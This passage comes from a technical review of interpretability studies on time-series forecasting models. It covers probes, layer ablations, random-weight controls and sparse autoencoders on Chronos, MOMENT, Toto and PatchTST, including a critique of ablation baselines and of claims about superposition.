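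Yang and colleagues ran a harder test, which measures whether a model's forecast changes correctly when its input changes. They generated pairs of series with the same noise that differed in only one parameter, such as the slope, and used the known equation to calculate how the two forecasts should differ. A response of 1 means that the forecasts differ by the right amount in the right direction, 0 means that they do not differ in that direction, and a negative value means that they differ in the opposite direction. If the forecast should climb by an extra unit per step but climbs by only an extra half unit, the response is 0.5. The median response was 0.46 relative to a forecaster given the equation, even though the probes had recovered most of the parameters almost perfectly. When the slope changed, the forecasts of three of the nine models moved in the wrong direction.

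The researchers then calculated, for each input, what change to the activation would produce the right forecast. Making this change worked, but changing the input usually moved the activation in a rather different direction. They also looked for changes that would produce shuffled, incorrect responses, and these often fitted into equally small subspaces. A few directions can therefore steer a forecast well without being the model's own representation of the property.

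Mavani and colleagues found a similar gap in Toto. They blended activations from series that were about to become bursty into those of calm series. As intended, this raised the output of a probe for future burstiness more than blending in activations from randomly chosen series did, but on average the forecasts were burstier in fewer than half of the cases. The random series were not matched to the bursty ones in other respects, which may have hidden an effect. In MOMENT, where they did match them, the probe's output also changed, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

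The choice of layer also matters. Bao and colleagues set the outputs of whole layers to zero in Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai. Every model had some layers, mostly in the middle, that could be removed with little damage. In TimesFM 2.5, removing all the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in layer 10 left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every dataset, while removing those in the first layer raised the error by at least 25 per cent on almost all of them. When the researchers chose the heads carefully, they could remove 28 per cent of that model's heads and two of its MLP layers and lose about 6 per cent in accuracy. Removing the same number at random could ruin the forecasts.

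Wiliński and colleagues had already found long blocks of layers with very similar activations. After they removed the inner layers of these blocks from MOMENT and finetuned it, the smaller model used less than half as much memory as the full model, and its errors on six datasets were about the same.

Redundancy, which language models also have, complicates ablation. A latent in a redundant layer could follow a trend perfectly and still have no measurable effect when removed. A forecast may also depend on something other than a named pattern. Bao and colleagues traced one common behaviour, in which Chronos copies an earlier stretch of the context into its forecast, to particular attention heads, and removing a single head could stop it. To copy, the model must match the present to the past, but it need not represent whether the copied stretch was a trend or a cycle.

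### Learned features or properties of the input

Heap and colleagues found that a language model with random weights can yield latents that seem interpretable. For time series, the broadest comparison of trained and random weights is *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026). It covers seven models: MOMENT in three sizes, Mantis in two versions, UniTS and NuTime. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim made five copies of each model with random weights, then trained four kinds of classifier on the activations of the original and the copies, keeping the models' weights fixed. The tasks came from a standard archive of labelled series, such as recordings of gestures and spoken digits.

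Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points over 183 comparisons, each between a pretrained model and copies of it with random weights on one dataset. The average gain per model ranged from 1.43 points for the middle-sized MOMENT to 5.19 for NuTime, and only NuTime's was statistically significant after correction for testing seven models. The pretrained model was more accurate in 127 comparisons and less accurate in 53. Individual results varied widely. Pretraining raised the smallest MOMENT's accuracy from 53 to 74 per cent on a dataset of worm movements, but lowered it from 49 to 27 per cent on one about the direction of hand movements.

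The trained and random versions of six models did not differ significantly, but each test used only 26 or 27 datasets and could have missed a real difference. The pooled result clearly favours pretraining, although it counts the same datasets repeatedly. The study covers classification, leaves out models built mainly for forecasting, such as Chronos, and trains no SAE. It does show that a random network preserves most of the information a classifier needs, so a latent that separates two kinds of series is weak evidence of learning.

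Mavani and colleagues report a larger effect of training in Toto. They trained linear probes to recognise labels of real monitoring data, and compared them with networks and decision trees trained directly on the raw values. The scores are F1 scores averaged over the classes:

| Label | Trained Toto | Random Toto | Best model on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
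| Type of measurement | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Part of the computer system | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Trained weights helped with every label, but Toto did better than the models trained on raw values only for the first two. Those models learned from just 500 series, so the raw values may contain more information than the models could extract. Toto's developers pretrained it on internal monitoring data that may overlap with the test data. Still, the sampling interval is a good candidate for something Toto learned, since the version with random weights scored only slightly above the 0.49 that probes reached with shuffled labels.

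How much a random network preserves also depends on how it encodes its input. Yu and colleagues point out that the smooth input network of a patch model places similar patches close together even before training. Chronos-T5 starts with an unrelated random vector for every bin, and its loss doesn't depend on which bins are neighbours. After training, the vectors have a clear low-dimensional structure, so the model has learned how the numbers are ordered. A latent for high values could therefore appear in a random patch model but probably not in a Chronos-T5 with random token vectors. If one appears only in the trained Chronos-T5, it may show only that the model has learned the order of its bins. A fairer control would keep the trained token vectors and randomise the other weights, as Heap and colleagues did in one version.

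## Sparse autoencoders on pretrained forecasting models

Three studies presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 trained SAEs on the activations of time-series foundation models. They cover Chronos-T5-Large, Chronos-2 and the largest version of MOMENT, and all three conclude that the method carries over from language models. The study of Chronos-T5-Large has the most detailed results, including hundreds of ablations, but the ablations are weaker evidence than they seem, probably because of the baseline.

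### Labels for Chronos-T5-Large

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, studied a model with 710 million parameters. Its encoder reads the past values and its decoder generates the forecast one value at a time. Mishra trained a TopK SAE at each of six points in the network, including early, middle and final encoder layers. Each SAE had 8,192 latents (an expansion factor of 8), of which 64 were active at each position.

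To label the latents, Mishra correlated their activity with the known properties of computer-generated series. This labelled 17.2 per cent of all latents and 59.8 per cent of those in the last encoder layer, so the other five dictionaries must average less than 9 per cent. In the encoder, early layers have latents for frequency, the middle has latents for abrupt changes, and the last layer has the widest range of concepts.

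Computer-generated series have exact labels, which is an advantage over descriptions written by a language model. But a search through thousands of latents will turn up some matches by chance. With 100 test series, for example, the best of 8,192 unrelated latents would typically reach a correlation of about 0.4. The number of labels affected depends on the number of series and the correlation threshold.

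A latent can also respond to something simpler than its label. Suppose a series stays at 1 for the first half and then jumps to 9. Its average is 5, so Chronos-T5 scales the two levels to 0.2 and 1.8. In a flat series, every value becomes 1. A latent that responds to any token near 1.8 would be active after the jump and never in the flat series, so it would correlate well with the label "abrupt change" without detecting change. Distinguishing it from a latent that does detect change would require series that reach a scaled value of 1.8 gradually.

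The correlations also do not separate specificity from sensitivity. A latent that activates only on jumps, but on just half of them, can get the same score as one that activates on every jump and also on spikes.

### How the study measured forecast errors

The ablations use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values. Chronos-T5 produces such forecasts by drawing many possible futures at random. If X and X′ are two independent draws and y is the value that actually occurs, then

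CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so an unsure forecaster scores best by reporting that uncertainty. Suppose a forecast gives 8 and 12 equal chances and the outcome is 12. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. The CRPS of a forecast with no spread is its absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 8 would have scored 4 and a forecast of exactly 12 would have scored 0.

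A lower CRPS is better, and CRPS has the same units as the data. Measuring a series in cents instead of dollars makes its CRPS a hundred times larger. An average over several series therefore depends mostly on those with large values, unless the researcher rescales the scores first. A change in CRPS is hard to judge without knowing the model's normal CRPS on the same data.

### The baseline problem

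Mishra set 392 latents to zero, one at a time, and every ablation made the CRPS worse. Random variation in the forecasts cannot explain this, because a latent with no effect would seem to improve them about half the time. Mishra concludes that all 392 latents are causally relevant.

The results from the last encoder layer make this doubtful. Mishra ablated 200 latents there, and the CRPS rose by almost the same amount each time, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.03. It is unlikely that 200 different latents would matter equally, to within about 1 per cent. In the neutrino model PolarBERT, by comparison, removing one latent changed the direction error by 0.03 degrees, and removing another raised it by 11 to 15 degrees.

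An error shared by all the ablations would explain the result. To ablate a latent, researchers usually replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, minus the latent's contribution zᵢdᵢ. The reconstruction is imperfect, so inserting it makes forecasts worse even when every latent is left in place. If the baseline is the unmodified model, the measured change has two parts:

CRPS(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) − CRPS(x) = [CRPS(x̂) − CRPS(x)] + [CRPS(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) − CRPS(x̂)]

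The first bracket is the increase in CRPS from inserting the SAE, which is the same for every latent in a layer. Only the second bracket depends on the latent. As an invented example in which the first bracket is much larger than the second, suppose the unmodified model has a CRPS of 10 and inserting the SAE raises it to 12.37.

| Latent removed | CRPS | Change from unmodified model | Change from SAE reconstruction |
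|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.37 | +2.37 | 0 |
| P | 12.40 | +2.40 | +0.03 |
| Q | 12.37 | +2.37 | 0 |
| R | 12.34 | +2.34 | −0.03 |

Compared with the unmodified model, all three latents seem to matter. In fact, Q has no effect, and the forecasts improve slightly without R.

The sparsity of the SAE makes this explanation more plausible. With 64 of 8,192 latents active at each position, an average latent is active at only four positions in a full context of 512. Removing it changes those four positions, while the reconstruction error affects all 512. Some latents are much more active than average, but for many latents, inserting the SAE probably has a larger effect than removing the latent.

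Inserting an SAE can harm a forecasting model. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* measures this effect separately for PatchTST. Replacing one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions raised the error on electricity data by 1.7 to 2.9 per cent, even with the largest dictionary, but made almost no difference on weather data.

Another of Mishra's results suggests that the 2.37 is mostly error from inserting the autoencoder. Removing many latents from the last encoder layer, one after another, improved the forecasts. If removing each latent raised the CRPS by 2.37 and the effects added up, removing ten would raise it by about 24. Redundancy could make the joint effect smaller than the sum, but it would not normally make the forecasts better. If the 2.37 is mostly insertion error, the individual effects may be close to zero or even negative, which is consistent with the improvement. Insertion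 error alone does not predict an improvement, though, because some of the latents would also have to add more error than information.

This explanation is an inference from the numbers. Mishra's abstract does not state which baseline the changes are measured from, and if it was the model with the SAE inserted, the near-identical effects need another explanation. Two checks would settle the matter: reporting the CRPS with the SAE inserted and nothing removed, and ablating latents that are never active on the test series. Ablating those latents has a true effect of exactly zero, so any measured change must come from something else.

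Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, avoid the problem by comparing the forecast error after an ablation with the error from the complete reconstruction, which leaves only the second bracket. As a control, they also subtract the latent's contribution from the original activation, giving x − zᵢdᵢ, so the reconstruction error is never introduced. They still describe their score as a measure of how sensitive the forecast is to one particular intervention, not as an estimate of a causal effect.

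Even with a correct baseline, a rise in CRPS shows only that the forecasts got worse. The claim about effect also requires the change to fit the latent's label. If a latent represents abrupt changes, removing it should worsen forecasts more for series with abrupt changes than for smooth ones. A latent could also change individual forecasts greatly without changing the average CRPS, if it made some better and others worse.

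### Comparing layers

The largest change from a single ablation was 38.61, for a latent in the middle of the encoder. That is about 16 times the mean change in the last layer. Mishra concludes that the most important latents are in the middle, although the last layer has the most labels. Mishra also concludes that Chronos-T5 relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than on recognising periodic patterns.

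Inserting the SAEs complicates this comparison too, because each layer's SAE has its own reconstruction error. Later layers may also amplify an error made in the middle of the encoder. Comparing latents within one layer is safer, since the effect of inserting the SAE is the same for all of them and cancels out. If most latents in the middle layer changed the CRPS by much less than 38.61, the top latent is probably important whatever the baseline was.

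The result seems to conflict with the redundancy that Bao and colleagues found in the middle layers of forecasting models. They removed six MLP layers and 28 per cent of the attention heads from Chronos-Bolt, and its CRPS rose by only 0.19 per cent. The public version of that model had been pretrained on the benchmark they used, which may have made its forecasts more robust. Still, it would be surprising if every one of 392 latents in a related model caused harm when removed on its own.

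The two findings about the middle layers can still both be true. Removing a layer takes away only what that layer adds to the residual stream, while removing a latent from the stream takes away part of what all the earlier layers have added. The middle of the stream can therefore carry vital information even if the middle layers add little themselves. The experiments also differ in that Bao and colleagues used the smaller Chronos-T5-base, tested it on simulated chaotic systems and looked most closely at its decoder. In the decoder, several forecasts were still possible after the middle layers, and the last layer narrowed them to one.

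The conclusion about abrupt changes is harder to reconcile with their work. They suggest that forecasting models succeed mainly by comparing the present with similar periods in the past, which is how a model would continue a periodic pattern. Mishra's ablations do not rule out that mechanism. Many interchangeable latents may represent periodicity, so that removing any one has little effect, while a sudden jump may depend on a single latent. The average CRPS also gives more weight to series with large errors, and errors tend to be large where a series jumps.

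Later authors have taken the result as settled. For example, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) cites it as having revealed causal feature hierarchies and does not mention the uniform effects in the last layer.

### Chronos-2 and MOMENT

Two workshop papers extend the method to other models, but their abstracts give few details. In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo and colleagues (2026) found sparse features that align with coherent temporal patterns, and they call the work an initial step. Their abstract reports no numbers and no test of whether the features affect the forecasts. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* identifies the model they used as Chronos-2.

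Because Chronos-2 takes patches as input, a latent that responds to rising patches could appear even in a version with random weights. A latent's agreement with temporal patterns is therefore weaker evidence of learning in Chronos-2 than in Chronos-T5.

The other paper, *TimeSAE: Mechanistic Interpretability for Time-Series Foundation Models*, studies MOMENT-1-large. (Oublal and colleagues' *TimeSAE* (2026) is a different method, which explains a model from its inputs and outputs.) The abstract describes the features as monosemantic and reports that 99.9 per cent of latent values are zero, with an R² of 0.79, which leaves 21 per cent of the activations' variance unexplained.

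The meaning of these figures depends on the size of the dictionary and how varied the activations are. If one latent in a thousand is active, a dictionary of 8,192 latents has about eight active per position, and one of 32,768 has about 33. Time-series models often use few of their dimensions, so a handful of principal components might explain as much variance as the SAE. Comparing the SAE with as many principal components as it has active latents per position would show whether an R² of 0.79 is impressive.

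The abstract makes a more interesting claim, that changing the values of specific latents steers MOMENT's forecasts in a predictable, linear way, as if each latent were an independent control. The paper presents this as confirmation of the linear representation hypothesis for time series.

But almost any direction could produce linear shifts. MOMENT converts its final activations into output values with a linear layer. Write W for the weights of that layer. If steering adds α times a direction d to the final activation x, the output before rescaling becomes

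W(x + αd) + b = Wx + b + αWd

The forecast shifts by αWd, which is proportional to α for every direction d, including a random one. Steering with two latents at once would also give the sum of their separate shifts, as expected of independent controls. In earlier layers the network is not linear, but a small enough change still has a roughly proportional effect, because smooth functions are approximately linear over small ranges. A more informative test is therefore whether the shift has the right shape. Steering a trend latent should tilt the forecast, and random directions of the same length should do so much less often. The abstract does not mention such a comparison.

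Nor can the directions all be at right angles if the dictionary has more latents than the 1,024 dimensions of MOMENT-1-large's activations.

### Which claims the studies test

The table shows which of the five claims about monosemantic latents have some reported evidence.

| Claim | Chronos-T5-Large | Chronos-2 | MOMENT-1-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Partly, through correlations | Match with temporal patterns, no figures | Asserted, no figures |
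| Sensitivity | Partly, through correlations | None reported | None reported |
| Nameability | Labels for 17.2% of latents | Match with temporal patterns, no figures | Asserted, no figures |
| Disentanglement | None reported | None reported | Independent steering effects, no figures |
| Effect | Ablations, with an uncertain baseline | None reported | Steering, with no random directions reported |

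The abstracts also mention none of the four controls: a model with random weights, raw neurons, several SAE training runs and a simple baseline. The most useful control for Mishra's labels would be a Chronos-T5 with random weights but trained token vectors. If nearly as many latents in its last encoder layer received labels, the 59.8 per cent would be little evidence of what the model had learned. Comparing the latents with a linear probe trained on the same generated series would show whether they detect the properties any better than a direction chosen to detect them.

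Retraining the SAEs matters most for the latent with the change of 38.61, because the lead of GraphCast's best cyclone latent varied greatly between training runs.

### Evidence from Toto, TimesFM and other models

Research on newer forecasting models has mostly used linear probes, edits to activations and the removal of whole components. This work does not show whether SAEs would find monosemantic latents in these models, but it is relevant to interpreting any that they did find.

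In their study of the monitoring model Toto, Mavani and colleagues used a control that would also suit SAEs. They kept all the trained layers but ran them in the wrong order, which preserves the weights but destroys any computation that depends on the order of the layers. The probe's F1 score for recognising how often a series was sampled fell from 0.77 to 0.57, about the same as with random weights (0.55). Its score for recognising the number of parallel series fell only from 0.47 to 0.43, compared with 0.25 for random weights, though the shuffled model's score varied widely between data splits. Some of what distinguishes a trained model from a random one may therefore not depend on the order of the layers. Training an SAE on the shuffled model could show which latents do depend on it.

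The same study gives a reason to be careful with labels from generated series. Mavani and colleagues trained a probe on monitoring data to predict coordination, meaning how far the parallel series in a dataset will shift in the same direction. When they applied it unchanged to other data, including weather and electricity, it did worse than always guessing the average. Toto may still represent coordination in those datasets, since a retrained probe might have found it. But a direction that tracks a property in one collection of series may not track it in another, and the same could be true of a latent labelled on artificial waves and trends.

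Yang and colleagues, whose nine models include Chronos-2, TimesFM, Toto and Moirai, tested something close to steering with a single latent. They replaced the corrective change to the activation that they had calculated for each input with one average direction, and adjusted only its length. The median response was 0.23, where 1 is the correct response. When they used a linear readout of the activation to choose a different direction for each input, the median rose to 0.58. Steering with a latent always changes the activation in the same direction, so it may be poorly suited to making precise changes to a forecast even if the latent's label is right. An SAE direction could do better than the average one, but nobody has compared the two on these models.

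Their results for Chronos-2 also give little sign of a preference for abrupt changes. The forecast responded at 0.64 of the reference level when they changed the frequency of a wave and at 0.62 when they changed a short pulse. Chronos-2 differs too much from Chronos-T5 for this to refute Mishra, and a pulse is only one kind of abrupt change.

Results depend on the data as well as the model. Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to real recordings and measured how well the forecasts followed them. At the highest strength, the response was 0.89 on electricity consumption and 0.71 on weather data, but −0.62 on readings from an electricity transformer, where the forecasts moved against the added trend. An ablation or steering result from one dataset could also reverse on another.

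Probes usually recover more information from a model's activations than the model uses, but TimesFM 3 shows the reverse for slope. Its forecasts respond almost perfectly to a change in slope, at 1.01 times the reference level. Yet the best linear probe recovers the slope with a correlation only 0.37 times that of the reference estimator, and nonlinear probes do not close the gap. The model must use the slope in some form that these probes miss. An SAE trained on the same activations might have no latent for trend, and a researcher who relied on it could wrongly conclude that the model ignores trends.

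## Whether small forecasting models use superposition

Pretrained models learn from many kinds of series, so they may need to store more features than they have dimensions. A small model trained on a single dataset may have enough dimensions for all its features. In that case it would not need superposition, and an SAE might have little to separate. Alper Yıldırım tests this on a small version of PatchTST in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*. The paper also proposes an explanation for why linear models forecast about as well as transformers.

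### The dispute over linear models

The puzzle began with DLinear, a forecasting model with no hidden layer, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, introduced as a simple baseline. DLinear splits the past values x into a trend and a remainder, multiplies each by its own matrix of weights and adds the results:

forecast = W₁Mx + W₂(x − Mx)

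Here M takes a moving average over 25 values, which gives the trend. A moving average is a weighted sum, so each forecast value is still a weighted sum of past values with fixed weights.

On nine datasets, the best of three such linear models had lower errors than five transformers, often by 20 to 50 per cent. The linear models received 336 past values and the transformers usually 96, but the transformers did not improve with longer inputs. When Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the past values in the exchange-rate data, the linear model's error rose by 27 per cent while the errors of three transformers stayed almost the same, so those transformers made little use of the order of the values.

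*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) responded to this result with PatchTST, a transformer that takes overlapping patches of 16 values instead of single values and processes each series in a dataset separately with the same weights. When forecasting road traffic 96 hours ahead, PatchTST had a mean squared error of 0.367, compared with 0.410 for DLinear. Its advantage was greatest on the larger datasets. On ETTh1, one of four small datasets about electricity transformers, both models had an error of 0.375.

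Linear models have remained competitive since then. Yıldırım cites FITS, which matches PatchTST using a single linear layer applied to a series' frequencies and about 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. He argues that this is because the standard datasets do not require the kind of complex features that transformers build for language.

### A transformer with one layer

Yıldırım trained PatchTST with one layer instead of the usual three or more, on eight datasets and for four forecast lengths each. The MLP layer has 256 neurons for electricity consumption, 192 for traffic and 128 for weather, but only 32 for exchange rates and the four electrical transformer datasets. The residual stream is always half as wide as the MLP layer.

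The argument depends on this small model being competitive, because a poor forecaster without superposition would show little about what good forecasts require. The model nearly matches PatchTST's published results on weather and electricity. Over the 28 settings with published PatchTST results, its error is about 3.5 per cent higher on average, and in one setting it is 16 per cent higher. Its error is lower than DLinear's published error in half of the 32 settings. On exchange rates, it does worse at every forecast length than a baseline from Zeng and colleagues that repeats the last value.

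Yıldırım concedes that the full PatchTST may use superposition to close the remaining gap, but considers this unlikely, because superposition would then contribute only to the last few per cent of accuracy. However, in Elhage and colleagues' small networks, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, which suggests that superposition would matter mostly for the last improvements.

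### Three predictions

Yıldırım trained SAEs on the activations of the MLP layer just after its nonlinear function. The dictionaries had half as many latents as the layer has neurons, the same number, or four times as many. He derived three predictions from the hypothesis that the layer relies on strong superposition:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The largest dictionary preserves the forecasts much better than the smallest | The change in error differed by 0.214 percentage points on average |
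| The extra latents are active | At most 7% were dead in 29 of 32 settings, and 55 to 66% in the other three |
| Amplifying the ten most active latents fivefold moves the forecasts | The forecasts moved by 0.031 on average and 0.061 at most |

For the first prediction, Yıldırım replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the forecast error changed. The average change was small. The small dictionary may already capture everything in the layer that affects the forecast, or the layer may affect the forecast so little that even a poor reconstruction does no harm.

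An experiment in the study's appendix helps to separate these explanations. Yıldırım set all of the layer's activations to zero, leaving the attention output and the residual stream in place. According to the appendix's table, this raised the error in 29 of 32 settings, with a median change of 5.8 per cent (the text gives 28 settings and 6.8 per cent). The effect reached 131 per cent for electricity, but on the four transformer datasets it never exceeded 8.3 per cent and was typically below 2 per cent. For exchange rates, the forecasts at one forecast length improved by 6.6 per cent without the layer.

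Combining the two experiments gives a version of loss recovered, calculated from forecast errors:

| Dataset and forecast length | Rise in error without the layer | Recovered by the smallest dictionary | Recovered by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 131.4% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Weather, 96 | 55.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| ETTh1, 96 | 7.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Traffic, 336 | 12.3% | 76% | 90% |
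| Traffic, 720 | 5.0% | 64% | 78% |

For electricity and weather, the layer clearly matters, and a small dictionary still captures nearly all of its contribution. This is the best evidence for Yıldırım's view. For traffic, however, the larger dictionary recovers noticeably more. This difference is hard to see in the average of 0.214 because half of the settings come from the transformer datasets, where the layer contributes little.

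Even for traffic, the improvement may not come from the larger dictionary, because the number of active latents also rose. At a forecast length of 336, the average per position was 0.3 with the smallest dictionary and 1.6 with the largest. With an average of 0.3, most positions had no active latents, so the SAE could output only a constant there. Yıldırım varied the sparsity penalty in 256 training runs and found that the number of active latents changed smoothly with it. But he reports only that number for these runs, not the forecast errors, so they do not show whether dictionary size would still make little difference if more latents were active. Liu and Xie, who also trained SAEs on PatchTST, chose settings with roughly 190 to 320 active latents per position.

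The paper's abstract mentions "large portions of overcomplete dictionaries remaining inactive", but this happened only with the traffic data, at three of the four forecast lengths. At the fourth, 0.3 per cent of the latents were dead. In the other settings nearly all the extra latents were active, as the superposition hypothesis predicted. Yıldırım replies that these latents help to reconstruct the activations but play no part in the forecast. If so, neither active nor dead latents would be evidence for superposition, so the prediction does not test the hypothesis.

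Dead latents are a poor sign of whether a model uses superposition, because their number depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet consisted mostly of dead latents. Mishra reports that only 4.8 per cent of latents were active in an early layer of Chronos-T5-Large, and 23.3 per cent in a middle one. If fewer dead latents meant more superposition, the small PatchTST would show more of it than Chronos.

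The shift of 0.031 in the third test is in units of each series' standard deviation and should be compared with the model's forecast error. The largest shift, 0.061, occurred on electricity data, where the model's average absolute error was 0.262, so the forecasts moved by almost a quarter of their usual error. However, if Yıldırım measured the shift from the unmodified model's forecasts, it also includes the SAE's reconstruction error, and the latents' own effect may be smaller. Amplifying random directions by the same amount would have given a useful reference value.

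The choice of latents is a bigger problem. Yıldırım took those with the highest total activation over the test data, which favours latents that are active most of the time, but superposition works best for rare features. A latent that is active in one forecast out of a hundred and moves that forecast by one standard deviation would add only 0.01 standard deviations to the average shift, and would probably not be among the ten selected.

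A small effect also does not imply that features have separate dimensions, because whether two features share a dimension does not determine how much either one matters. Redundancy of the kind Bao and colleagues found in large forecasting models would also make these effects small, with or without superposition.

### Superposition that the tests could miss

Even a perfect result on the first test would not rule out superposition, as the three features in a plane from the beginning of this reference show. Take an SAE with only two latents. Its encoder adds 1 to each of the two coordinates, and its decoder subtracts 1 again:

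z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 1)  z₂ = ReLU(x₂ + 1)

x̂₁ = z₁ − 1  x̂₂ = z₂ − 1

All the activations in that example have coordinates between −1 and 1, so the ReLU never removes anything and the reconstruction is exact. A larger dictionary could not preserve the network's output any better, although the plane holds three features in superposition. The two latents would be polysemantic and almost always active, and a high sparsity penalty would discourage this solution. But the example shows that a small dictionary can preserve the output because the activations occupy few dimensions, however many features share them.

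The SAEs for PatchTST were sparser than this. On the transformer datasets, the smallest dictionary had 16 latents, of which three to five were active on average. The success of these SAEs is therefore some evidence that the layer contains few features, and not only that it uses few dimensions. Running the same three tests on a network known to use superposition, such as those of Elhage and colleagues, could show how strong this evidence is, but the study has no such positive control.

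Yıldırım concludes only that forecasting transformers can forecast competitively without any superposition that his tests detect, not that they never use it. He notes that a different kind of SAE might find more structure, that he examined only the MLP layer, and that medical or financial data may require richer features than the standard datasets. He also trained each model with a single random seed.

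Not finding superposition in the MLP layer is weak evidence about the narrower parts of the network, because the MLP layer is the widest part and should separate features most easily. He argues that this makes the result more informative, but the layer's width makes it less informative. The layer has 32 neurons and the residual stream has 16 dimensions, so the neurons cannot all write to the stream in directions at right angles. If each neuron stood for a different feature and all of them mattered, the stream would hold those features in superposition.

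PatchTST's design may also explain why the MLP layer matters so little on the small datasets. The residual stream carries the patches past the attention and MLP layers to the output, where a linear layer turns them into a forecast. With 42 patches, 16 dimensions and 96 forecast values, this last layer has 42 × 16 × 96 = 64,512 weights, assuming Yıldırım kept the original output layer. DLinear also has 64,512 weights (2 × 336 × 96). A small PatchTST can therefore do much of what DLinear does even without using the MLP layer, and the lack of detectable superposition in that layer may be due more to this shortcut than to the data.

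### Are the neurons already monosemantic?

If a layer has no superposition, its neurons might be monosemantic without an SAE. This is plausible for the neurons that Yıldırım studied, because they come just after a nonlinear function. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in Bricken and colleagues' models with one active neuron at a time. A layer with only 32 neurons may also save space by using one neuron for several patterns that rarely occur together, which would be a form of superposition.

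The study does not test this. Yıldırım deliberately does not examine which inputs activate a neuron or a latent, because Heap and colleagues had shown that latents can look interpretable even in random networks. His results therefore concern the number and effects of latents, not their meaning.

One person could easily run the test by looking at all 32 neurons, using generated series with known trends, cycles and jumps. Chance matches would be a smaller problem than in a large dictionary. With 100 test series, the best of 32 unrelated neurons would typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with a given property, compared with about 0.4 for the best of 8,192 latents. If the neurons turned out to be monosemantic, a readable latent in such a model could not be credited to the SAE.

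### Why the results for Chronos look different

Yıldırım's conclusion seems to conflict with Mishra's, who concludes that every latent tested in Chronos-T5-Large affects the forecasts. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Small PatchTST | Chronos-T5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 24 in the encoder, 24 in the decoder |
| Training data | One dataset per model | About 890,000 series from many fields |
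| Activations | Neurons of the MLP layer | Mostly the residual stream |
| Size of the activations | 32 to 256 | 1,024 |
| Latents | 16 to 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Active latents per position | 0.3 to 10.4 | 64 |
| Intervention | Ten latents multiplied by five | One latent set to zero |
| Measure | Movement of the forecast | Increase in forecast error |

The two studies have little else in common, but Mishra ran the ablations on the same family of transformer datasets that makes up half of Yıldırım's benchmark. Simple test data alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The range of training data might, because a model that must forecast web traffic, sales and temperatures can use many features that are absent from any one series, which makes superposition useful.

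The difference in measurement may matter just as much. Mishra defines the effect of an ablation as the error after it minus the original error, which supports the suspicion that much of the measured effect comes from inserting the SAE. Yıldırım reports the error from inserting the SAE separately. The steering results in *TimeSAE*, where MOMENT's output changes predictably, are not on a scale comparable to 0.031.

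The two conclusions are compatible. Mishra used one dictionary size and did not examine neurons, so the Chronos results do not show that Chronos uses superposition, even if all the latents have real effects. Repeating Yıldırım's comparison of dictionary sizes on an MLP layer of Chronos would test this more directly. Setting single latents to zero in the small PatchTST, with the complete reconstruction as the baseline, would show whether the difference in effects is real.

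### A small speech classifier

Small models trained for other tasks have received less attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) studies a three-layer transformer that identifies which of nine men is speaking in a short recording of Japanese vowels. Each recording has 12 series of 25 time steps. After training on 270 recordings, the model correctly classified 97.6 per cent of 370 others.

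The November 2025 version of this work contains a section on SAEs, with results that Kalnāre and colleagues call provisional, although Yıldırım describes the work as not using SAEs. The researchers trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the output of the first MLP layer and looked for the recordings that most strongly activated each latent at a given time step. For latent 15 at step 22, all the top recordings came from speaker 8 and had a similar shape, with simultaneous peaks in three of the series and a dip in a fourth. The researchers suggest that the latent detects a pattern typical of this speaker.

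A simpler possibility is that the latent responds to speech in general, and one speaker dominates its top examples because that speaker's recordings are long. The original recordings last between 7 and 29 steps, and the dataset's standard version cuts or pads them to 25, so only the longer ones still contain speech at step 22. Comparing the latent's values at all time steps, and on recordings of equal length, would help to rule this out.

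*Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), the bachelor's thesis on which the paper builds, gives another reason for caution. Its appendix lists latent 5 as a sign of speaker 9 at step 23, speaker 8 at step 22 and speaker 7 at step 21. At step 20, the latent's top recordings come from several speakers. The latent is not specific to one speaker, although it would seem to be if we looked only at step 21, 22 or 23. It may still respond to one kind of sound that these speakers make at different moments, but the thesis does not test that.

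Another latent, number 41, is often active for speaker 3. It was also active on a recording of speaker 2 that the model wrongly attributed to speaker 3, which is consistent with the latent contributing to the error. Kalnāre and colleagues describe how to test this by changing the latent's value and feeding the result back into the model, but they did not run the test. Their causal evidence is about attention instead. When they copied the output of one first-layer attention head from a correctly classified recording into the misclassified one, the probability of the correct speaker rose from 0.11 to 0.79.

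## Sparse autoencoders redesigned for time series

A standard SAE reconstructs each activation separately, regardless of which variable it belongs to or what came just before it. Liu and Xie argue that this is poorly suited to forecasting models. With one dictionary for all variables, a latent can represent one pattern in oil temperature and an unrelated one in electrical load. Neighbouring patches are often similar, but the loss doesn't penalize the SAE for representing them with different latents. Shrinkage may also do more harm in time series than in text, because people want to know how steep a rise is as well as whether there is one.

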